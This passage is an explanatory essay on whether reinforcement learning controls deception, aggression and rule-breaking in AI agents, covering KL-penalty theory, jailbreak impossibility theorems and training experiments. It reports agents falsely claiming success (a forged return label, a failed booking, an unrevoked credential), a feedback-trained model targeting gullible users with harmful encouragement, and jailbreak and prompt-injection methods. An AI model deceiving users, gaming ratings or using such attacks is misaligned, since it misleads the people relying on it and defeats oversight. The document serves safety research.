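# How far reinforcement learning controls deception and aggression in AI agents, and what jailbreaks show about that control

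## What reinforcement learning does to a language model, and what it means to control the result

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training to make the model useful and to stop it from deceiving people, coercing them or breaking rules. The second purpose has become more important as models have moved from answering questions to acting on a user's behalf, for instance by sending email or running code. How far the training succeeds is an open question. Some users try to get around it with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model do what its training taught it to refuse. Whether a successful jailbreak shows that a model is under weak control depends on what reinforcement learning changes in the model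 and on what "control" means.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Because its training text contains both candid and fraudulent reports, it can continue either. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly says in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that pretraining leaves a model with many tendencies, some of which the developer does not want.

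In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model to reproduce good answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning does not need such answers. The model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in a given situation. They usually keep a copy of the model from before this round of training, called the reference model, and penalize the policy when its probabilities move away from the copy's (the KL penalty). Without this penalty, language models often drift into nonsensical text, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and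 colleagues, 2023). The penalty also means that the starting model's behavior, including its unwanted habits, continues to influence the finished model.

The reward can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and this reward model then scores the policy's outputs. The reward model learns to predict people's approval, which depends on what they can see. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment that used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters watched flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object because the raters could not tell this from a real grasp.

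Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining. Flattery is less likely to sway a program than a person, but a program can reward only what it can check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that the method suits mathematics and coding but does not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. It is usually hard to verify whether an agent has given a candid account of its work.

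The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can see how long each part of training took. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of base training for the 32-billion-parameter version, most of them spent on 5.5 trillion tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning, training on better and worse answers, and RLVR together took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. Computing time is a poor measure of influence on conduct, but the figures show that reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has most of its repertoire.

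### From assistant to agent

An agent is a language model run in a loop. Software passes the model's output to tools, such as a mail program or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back to the model as new input until the task ends. The user typically sees the request and the final report, but little of what happens in between.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated everyday applications. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the email with the return label to a friend. Forwarding failed because the attachment was unreadable, and one agent told the user so. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it as if it were the forwarded label and reported that it had sent the printable return label. The second run received the higher score for task completion.

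Zhang and colleagues tested finished models and did not train them on that score, but a developer could use it as the reward. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose three attempts admit the failure and score 0, while a fourth forges the label and scores 1. The average is 0.25, so the algorithm makes what the agent wrote throughout the forged run more likely, including the false report, and makes the three honest attempts less likely.

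The underlying difficulty is called credit assignment. A single reward at the end covers a long series of different decisions and, as *TRACE* (2026) explains, does not identify which turns made a good answer more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, calls the problem "largely unsolved" for long tasks, although researchers have begun to build rewards for single turns. More precise credit assignment would not by itself make agents more honest. The forged file raised the score, so a method that is good at finding the steps that raise scores would reinforce the forgery. Discouraging it takes a reward that depends on how the agent got its result, so a person or an automated system has to inspect the agent's steps.

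### Deception, aggression and breach of limits

Deception here means creating or sustaining a false belief to reach a goal. The agent with the forged label is an example. Aggression covers threats, coercion, escalation of a conflict and harm to a rival. For example, an agent bargaining for a seller would be aggressive if it threatened to publish the buyer's private messages unless the buyer met its price. An agent breaches stated limits when it does something its developer or user has ruled out, such as editing a live database when it had permission to change only the test copy. All three may occur in one run, but a training method that reduces one may not reduce the others.

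The words "in order to reach a goal" are hard to apply because nobody observes an agent's goals directly. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining deception as a final report that indicates success when the record of the run shows failure. This definition is easy to apply, but taken literally it also includes an agent that sincerely misjudged its own result. Zhang and colleagues count concealment (leaving out a material fact) and equivocation (evasive wording) only where the record shows that the agent had already encountered the problem. Their third category, falsification, requires an explicit claim that the record contradicts, with no separate condition about what the agent knew. Falsification accounts for most of the classified cases in most of the models they tested, and some of those cases may be careless invention rather than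 lying in the everyday sense.

*DecepEval* (2026) describes a clearer case. An agent had to revoke a security credential, but its tool calls failed. It correctly noted that it could not reach the resource and did not know whether the credential was still valid, then reported the revocation workflow as completed. A careless falsehood and a knowing one may do equal damage to the person relying on the report, but they call for different remedies in training. An agent that misreads its tool results needs better skills, whereas this agent had read them correctly.

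### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Almost any agent that can write a text file is capable of forging a return label. The more interesting quantity is its propensity to do so, meaning how often it does it in a stated range of situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, and models them differently from capabilities. The probability of success on a task rises steadily with capability, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. For example, given a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, a timid chooser takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, and both miss the second, which has the highest expected value. To model this, the paper multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising at the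 lower edge of an acceptable band and one falling at the upper edge, and estimates where on the scale a model sits.

Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behavior on held-out tasks, which is some evidence that a propensity belongs to the model and is not merely a product of the test. But the evidence comes from mild traits that the researchers induced by prompting, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so deception may not be as predictable.

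Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object to the usual practice of reporting one overall rate, because the rate depends on the mixture of situations in the test. In *AgentDecept*, for example, an AI judge found deception in none of the Claude Opus 5 runs it could decide and in 24.8% of such runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But all 477 task variants contained some source of pressure, such as a corrupted file or an order from an apparent superior. A different mixture of situations could change these rates and perhaps the models' ranking.

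Safety training mostly changes what a model tends to do. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the view that such training often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and leaves them in place. Developers can also try to keep a capability from forming by filtering the pretraining text. The survey cites 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered text that withstood 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on text related to biological threats. Filtering probably could not keep a model from learning concealment in the same way, since an agent that can write a true report has nearly all the skill it needs to write a false one.

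### Removed, suppressed and hidden tendencies

A developer might find an agent concealing a failed step in 20 of 100 test runs, train it to stop, and then find no concealment in another 100 runs. At least three different states of the model would produce that result.

The tendency may be removed, so that neither changed inputs nor modest retraining brings it back. Such an agent admits failures even with tools it never used in training, when a prompt is written to talk it out of doing so, and after the developer has trained it further on something else. The tendency may instead be suppressed, meaning that it is rare in ordinary use, including in situations the tests do not cover, but can return under deliberate pressure or retraining. Such an agent is usually honest with its users, but a carefully built prompt or a short round of fine-tuning can make it forge labels again. Finally, the tendency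 may be hidden, meaning that it is rare in the tests used but still appears in ordinary situations outside them, without any attacker. Such an agent admits when it cannot read an attachment, because its training and tests included many such cases, but still conceals failed bank transfers. "Hidden" does not imply that the model plans to conceal the tendency. The training may have covered too few situations, although a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would produce the same pattern.

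For an ordinary user, the hidden tendency is the most troublesome of these, since it does harm without anyone provoking it. Removal is the hardest to establish, because testers who retrain a model to bring the conduct back can report only that they failed. The retraining has to be modest, since enough examples of concealment could teach it to a model that never had the tendency. A fair test would compare how much retraining the treated model needs before it conceals things with how much a model without that history needs.

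### Four measures of control

These distinctions give us four measures of whether training controls a kind of behavior. The table applies them to the agent that concealed failed steps.

| Measure | How to test it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| How far the average rate falls | Repeat the kinds of task used before training and count concealed failures | Training had little effect |
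| Whether the reduction holds in untrained situations | Break other tools, in other kinds of work | A hidden tendency |
| Whether it survives deliberate pressure | Search for prompts that bring concealment back | A suppressed tendency |
| Whether it survives further training | Fine-tune the agent on examples of concealment, or on unrelated material, and test again | A suppressed tendency |

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first and last of these. The researchers plant a bad habit in a model, train it away, and then retrain the model on either the data that planted the habit or ordinary reasoning exercises, to see whether the habit returns. They also require the model to keep its general abilities, a condition that applies to every row of the table. One of their results shows why this is needed. They had taught a small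 model, Qwen3-4B, to follow planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, and it did so on 71.9% of the questions that it answered correctly without a hint. A method that trains directly against the bad examples reduced this to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with a hint correctly. Similarly, an agent could lie about returns less often only because it never completes one.

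Researchers use "pressure" in two senses. *AgentDecept* simulates pressures that an agent could meet in ordinary work, such as usage quotas and notices from a superior, and an agent's behavior under them is relevant to the second measure. The third measure concerns deliberate pressure, in which someone searches for an input that makes the agent misbehave.

### Jailbreaks, planted instructions and retraining

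The best-known form of deliberate pressure is the jailbreak, which NIST defines as a prompt attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. The user may tell the model to begin its reply by agreeing, which makes a refusal less likely to follow, or write the request in a code that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. Jailbreakability is how easily such attempts succeed, expressed as a success rate at a stated level of effort. The effort must be stated because the rate could be low after ten attempts by a novice but high after a week's work by a specialist. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

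Two other attacks can have results similar to those of a jailbreak. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a dishonest seller might add a line to the return-label message telling the agent to report the return as complete. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The victim is often the user. An agent that follows the planted instruction may have failed to tell whose instructions it should follow, which is a different weakness from a readiness to deceive.

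The other attack changes the model itself. Anyone who has the weights, or access to a fine-tuning service, can train refusals away, and the altered model then complies with plainly worded requests it would have refused before. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so a new conversation starts from the original model. Jailbreak success rates are therefore evidence about the third measure of control and retraining experiments about the fourth, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

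## What theory predicts about penalised behaviour

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes low-reward behaviour rarer, but in theory not impossible. This is one reason to expect jailbreaks, and it helps explain how the same model can behave well in nearly every conversation and badly in a few.

### How far a penalty lowers the odds

For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model produces the output y, let p(y) be the same probability in the model under training, and let r(y) be the reward. Training tries to maximise

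average r(y) − β × KL(p, p₀)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, p₀) is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs y. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to outputs that used to be improbable. The coefficient β sets how heavily such changes are penalised.

Without the penalty, the best possible policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). With the penalty, the best possible policy is

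p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. The objective can be rewritten as β log Z minus β times the divergence between p and this target distribution. Since Z does not depend on p, the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals the target. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayes' rule: the reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, so y can also stand for every step of a run, including the final report.

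Now suppose that misconduct earns Δ less reward than good conduct. When we take the ratio of the two probabilities, Z cancels:

new odds of misconduct = old odds × exp(−Δ/β)

A finite penalty therefore divides the odds of misconduct by exp(Δ/β) but never brings them to zero. Here Δ is the penalty minus any gain in task score from the misconduct. With Δ/β = 5, the odds are divided by about 148. If the misconduct is concealing failed steps, and the reference model does this 10% of the time on ordinary tasks, the rate falls to about 0.07%. In a context where the reference model would conceal them 99% of the time, the odds fall from 99:1 to about 2:3, a rate of 40%.

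| Reference model's rate of misconduct | Rate after training with Δ/β = 5 | Rate after training with Δ/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07% | 0.0005% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 31% |

The penalty divides the odds of the behaviour by the same number in every row, but the resulting probability ranges from negligible to almost unchanged. Doubling the penalty is enough to suppress the behaviour in the 99% context but not in the 99.99% one. A test on ordinary tasks would not reveal these differences.

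Korbak and colleagues also describe a target distribution that rules out misconduct. It sets the probability of banned outputs to zero and rescales the reference probabilities of the permitted ones. But training only approximates this target, and a language model normally gives every token some positive probability. How much this matters depends on how likely the banned outputs remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small, and for most purposes such a probability is as good as zero.

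### Two assumptions behind the example

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the penalty is the same in both contexts. The first assumption is roughly true for some methods. Best-of-N, for example, samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that this method comes close to the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence on a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset.

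Other training procedures depart from the formula. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. *ARMOR* (2026) resets the reference model to the best model so far in its experiments on the KL penalty, and describes this as typical of long training runs. In principle, such resets let penalties on a behaviour accumulate, so two rounds at Δ/β = 5 would have the same effect as one round at 10. *ARMOR* also found that the KL penalty was not enough to keep training both stable and improving, partly because it does not penalise the model for no longer producing good outputs that the reference model would have produced.

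The assumption that penalties are equal across contexts is harder to defend. Training scores only the outputs that the model produces during training, so the effective penalty in a context that did not appear there depends on how well the training generalises. If it does not generalise at all, a behaviour that occurred 99% of the time in that context before training will still occur 99% of the time afterwards. The reward may also be wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, in which a few outputs receive scores far above their true worth.

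In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping a more capable agent close to a model that only predicts trustworthy behaviour is not a reliable way to control it. They concede that current systems are too weak to show this failure precisely, but they fine-tuned a language model and found some evidence that the argument is relevant in practice.

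### Why a long enough prompt can bring out rare conduct

The odds formula takes the context as given, but a jailbreaker can choose it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) examines what a jailbreaker can achieve this way. It treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α, which might, for example, reflect different parts of the training data. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and a prompt counts as misaligning the model if it makes the expected score of the model's next sentence sufficiently negative.

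A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved components give to the prompt, then

odds of the ill-behaved component after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋/P₊

Text that is much more typical of the ill-behaved component can therefore outweigh a very small α. The theorem needs two conditions. The ill-behaved component must remain bad after every possible prompt, with an expected score no higher than some negative number γ. It must also be distinguishable: each further sentence drawn from it must, on average, favour it over the well-behaved component by more than a fixed amount of log-likelihood, however much text has come before. Call this amount d. (Wolf and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.) Then for any small ε there is a prompt of length

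(1/d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

in sentences, that pushes the expected score below γ + ε.

This result is strong because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the ill-behaved component becomes rarer. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, an α of one in a million gives a length of about 3.5 sentences, and an α of one in a trillion gives about 6.3. The attacker therefore needs fewer than three extra sentences when the component is a million times rarer. Combined with the earlier formula, this means that if reinforcement learning lowered the component's weight by a factor of exp(5), the attacker would need one more sentence.

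Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common safeguards. If the developer places a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text, the prompt length that guarantees a successful attack grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the attacker has to supply more text in total because of the model's own well-behaved replies. Sampling n replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/d sentences to the prompt length needed for the guarantee.

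The researchers also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. Nobody knows how to extract an ill-behaved component from a model, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a model on statements that express an undesirable trait, such as low agreeableness. Text sampled from the stand-in shifted the chat model toward the trait within a few sentences, close to the three they had estimated from the theory. This shows that the mechanism can operate in a real model. It is weaker evidence that the chat model already contained such a component, because the researchers had trained the stand-in to express the trait.

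Wolf and colleagues estimated that d was about five times higher for the chat model than for its pretrained version. RLHF may therefore make bad conduct rarer but easier for a prompt to single out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

### Does the mixture describe real models?

Wolf and colleagues write in their abstract that a prompt can trigger any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of showing, but their theorem applies only if the model has a persistently ill-behaved component that a prompt can select. An agent that misreports its results at random once in 1,000 reports, whatever has gone before, has no such component. Its earlier false reports are no evidence about the next one, so no prompt can raise the rate. The theorem does apply to an agent that tells the truth in almost every run but continues to deceive once it has started. Real models probably have tendencies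 of both kinds.

One test is to fill a prompt with examples of bad conduct and measure how quickly the model picks it up. If safety training has only lowered the weight of the bad component, the trained model should start from a lower rate of bad conduct but learn from the examples as readily as before. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found this pattern when they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

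Arora and colleagues also trained toy models on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning mostly changed the prior. With more, the models also lost some of their knowledge of the other four sources, although larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped working. So training can do more than lower a weight, at least in a toy model. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They did not use reinforcement learning proper.

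Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested a similar Bayesian model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They gave Llama up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, then asked it whether it would say a new statement. The Bayesian model predicted Llama's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. Llama's answers hardly matched the persona when there were few examples. As examples were added, the match rose quickly and then levelled off, as the mixture account implies.

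But the weight of the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. Wolf and colleagues' main theorem assumes that each sentence adds at least a fixed amount on average. They use a weaker assumption in an appendix, under which the required prompt may be longer. Yes-or-no answers about a persona are also very different from an agent's actions, so the high correlation does not show that examples would lead an agent to forge emails in the same way.

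### Counting harmful answers

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a mixture. It splits a prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (how it is requested). An attacker can change only the query. The paper assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that safety training makes the harmful ones less probable without eliminating them.

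Su and colleagues then represent the model's behaviour as a point in a space whose coordinates are the probabilities of all possible answers. The point lies in the "harmful zone" when the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. This threshold should be very small, since an attacker who can try about 1/p times can expect to get one harmful answer. Changing the query moves the point by at most ε. The theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that such a move reaches the harmful zone. The bound rises with ε and with the ratio of harmful to safe answers. They expect this ratio to be high, because a harmful answer can take many forms and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones.

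The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is a stronger claim than the theorem proves. The theorem assumes that the attacker has the power to shift the model's behaviour and does not explain where that power comes from. The bound also weakens as training concentrates the model's behaviour in very safe parts of the space, and eventually it guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues add that their framework may not fully cover conversations with several turns, which makes it harder to apply to agents.

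The KL penalty pulls the trained model toward whatever the reference model would do with a harmful request, so they change the request that the reference model receives, for instance by adding an instruction to follow ethical standards. In the earlier example, if this instruction lowered the reference model's rate from 99% to 10%, the same penalty would leave the trained model's rate at 0.07% instead of 40%.

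The measured gain was smaller. Su and colleagues tested the idea with DPO on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, which they posed both plainly and with ten kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 36.95%. On 100 requests from another set, AdvBench, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. A general helpfulness score also fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but the KL penalty's pull toward the reference model evidently explains only part of these models' weakness.

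### Why the penalty may be weaker in some contexts

The accounts so far mostly explain jailbreaks by saying that the context makes bad conduct more probable. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two hypotheses about how safety training itself can fail.

Training gives the model competing objectives: to continue text plausibly, to do what the user asks and to refuse some requests. If these conflict in a given situation, the model may behave unsafely. In the odds formula, the other objectives offset part of Δ. An agent faces a milder version of this conflict when it can either complete a task or admit that it could not.

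Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities extend beyond what its safety training covered. Pretraining uses much more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so the model can understand and carry out kinds of request that safety training never included. In these cases Δ may be close to zero. The same mechanism could produce a hidden tendency, such as concealing failed bank transfers but not unreadable attachments.

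Wei and colleagues used each hypothesis to design new attacks, which worked better than existing ones on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Their success supports using the hypotheses to predict where safety training is weak, but it does not establish what happened inside those 2023 models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported further experimental support for mismatched generalisation.

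Wei and colleagues argue that scale will not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training optimises. Scale could make mismatched generalisation worse, since a more capable model can do more things that its safety training did not cover. They propose "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument does not rule this out, so it is less pessimistic than the impossibility theorems. If developers extend safety training to new kinds of input as fast as the model's abilities grow, the mismatch should shrink.

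### Why later training can pull a model back

Changing a model's weights can also bring back penalised behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return toward their pretrained behaviour under further training. They reason from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the length of the encoding measures how well the model fits the text. Because the model has limited capacity, fitting one dataset better can mean fitting another worse.

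In the theorem by Ji and colleagues, a large dataset represents pretraining, a much smaller one represents alignment, and a third, smaller still, represents later fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning dataset grows, the model's fit to each of the other two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's own size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen on the order of 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same pull.

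The proof assumes that the datasets have a particular statistical form, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The theorem is therefore best treated as a reason to run experiments.

Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. To test what they call resistance, they saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning and trained versions on one another's answers. Moving a later version back toward an earlier one produced a lower training loss than moving the earlier one forward, in every comparison across three Llama models and three datasets. But some of the differences were tiny, and the two directions used different target texts, so the loss may have been lower because an earlier version's answers are easier to predict.

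Their evidence for what they call rebound is more relevant to control. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe replies, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. The initial drop was also steeper in the larger of the Qwen models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

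These models are all small by current standards, and their good behaviour came from supervised fine-tuning, so it is uncertain whether reinforcement learning produces the same rebound. If it does, more safety training of the same sort would be a poor defence against anyone who can change the weights.

### What the theorems leave open

Wolf and colleagues' theorem proves that a prompt exists, but not that someone can find it easily. The prompt may be only a few sentences long, but there are an enormous number of possible passages of that length. They construct the prompt by sampling text from the ill-behaved component, which an attacker cannot access directly. The fine-tuned stand-in shows that an approximation may be enough, but an attacker would still have to make one, and its text might not work on the target.

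The existence of such a prompt also doesn't show that it is likely to turn up in ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in a million resembles the 99% context in the earlier example. At a rate of 40% after training, such conversations would add only 0.00004 percentage points to the average rate of misconduct. Such a weakness can matter very little in ordinary use, but it matters much more if an attacker can create the rare context at will.

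Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on input length could in principle stop an attack. But with d = 5, ε = 0.1 and a limit of 20 sentences, α would have to be below about one in 10⁴² before the prompt guaranteed to work exceeded the limit. Even then, a shorter prompt might work, because the theorem gives a sufficient length, not necessarily the minimum.

Safeguards outside the model change the conclusion more, because the theorems describe only what the model will produce. A deployed agent may also have filters on its inputs and outputs, and software that withholds certain permissions. An agent without write access to a live database cannot edit it, whatever text it generates. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there can be harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones.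 But the proof uses a specially constructed model that can read messages hidden with a key. Like the jailbreak theorems, it rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't show that a particular filter will fail against ordinary attackers.

Several of the theoretical predictions are open to experiment:

- If the optimum is a good description and the penalty is uniform, training should lower the log-odds of misconduct by the same amount in every context. Researchers can check this by measuring the reference and trained models in the same set of contexts. A smaller shift in unfamiliar contexts would point to mismatched generalisation, and a smaller shift where honesty costs task reward would point to competing objectives.
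- If a persistent bad component exists, misconduct should rise along an S-shaped curve as examples of it accumulate in the prompt. A rate that stayed flat would suggest isolated errors or a tendency that training had removed.
- If models are elastic, a small amount of further training should bring back conduct that took much more training to suppress, and larger models should lose their good behaviour faster.

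No experiment can confirm that a probability is exactly zero. If an agent conceals nothing in 3,000 independent runs, its true rate of concealment in those conditions could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Shorter tests rule out less. In the worked example, the rate on ordinary tasks was 0.07%. At that rate, a test of 100 ordinary runs would find no concealment about 93% of the time, even if the agent's rate in another context were 40%.

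## Training experiments in which rewards produce deception and rule-breaking

The same odds formula applies when misconduct earns more reward than good conduct. Training then increases the odds of misconduct, so a behavior that was rare in the reference model can become common. Researchers have tested this by training models on rewards with a known flaw and measuring what the models learned.

### Learning which users to manipulate

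A company can train its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are much cheaper than ratings from paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) simulated this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the conversations. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model and trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad.

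Some of the simulated users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use. Others were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, and others asked about politics. The task most like an agent's work was making a booking with a tool that returned an error the user could not see.

Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all the conversations. Within a few rounds it behaved harmfully, and it became more extreme as training continued. It told a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose that taking a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. Users who wanted a booking tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or to carry on as if it had never called the tool. The false claim resembles the forged return label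 in *AgentDecept*, but here we can compare the model before and after training and see that the reward produced the behaviour.

Every user in those runs rewarded bad conduct, which is unrealistic. For the conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues therefore split users into a "gameable" group, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and a larger group who preferred sound advice. The model could read a memory file that described each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others appropriately. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a user called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. When the file described Mateo as independent, the model offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the model told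 him that his staff were weak and his wife should be more submissive.

The model can learn to target gullible users without forming a plan to find them. Training changes the probability of a reply given everything in the context, including the memory file. Harmful encouragement earns a high rating when the file contains signs of gullibility and a low one when it does not, so training makes such encouragement more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

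An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two rates could move under the odds formula. Suppose the reference model gives harmful encouragement 0.1% of the time to everyone, and that the reward difference divided by β is 7, in favour of encouragement for gameable users and against it for the rest. At the optimum, the rate would be about 52% for gameable users and less than 0.0001% for the others. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rate is only about 1%. A test whose prompts contain no signs of gullibility would find almost no harmful encouragement. KTO does not optimise exactly this objective, but it creates the same incentive.

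Williams and colleagues found similar targeting in follow-up runs in which half the users were gameable and the clues were less obvious. The model could learn to tell the two groups apart from an arbitrary character trait, a subtle difference in the user's first message, or something that emerged only in the second exchange, though it did so slightly less well in some of these runs.

The researchers then gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. This is a hidden tendency as defined earlier.

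### Why the attempted fixes fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety data to every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those scores might have concluded that the fix had worked. A likely reason is that the model learned good conduct in the kinds of conversation the safety data covered, while user ratings continued to reward harm in others.

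The second fix was to have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general question about harm, a list of principles, and a five-point scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, the filter removed much of the bad conduct, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline cases that passed.

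In the booking task, filtering could stop the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking. It could no longer earn reward by lying obviously, but it could still earn reward by avoiding telling users that the booking had failed. For example, one user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

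The main limitation is that the experiments involved no real people. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds if even a small minority of real users give such ratings. Most of the training also covered only one or two exchanges, because training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable. The danger may be smaller with paid annotators, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and so cannot target that person's weaknesses.

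The researchers also let the trained models reason in a private scratchpad. Some of the reasoning was consistent with a manipulative strategy, but the reasoning most noticeably justified whatever the training had rewarded. A model can therefore learn to deceive users without writing down an intention to do so, so its written reasoning is an unreliable way to detect deception.

### Loopholes in tests and graders

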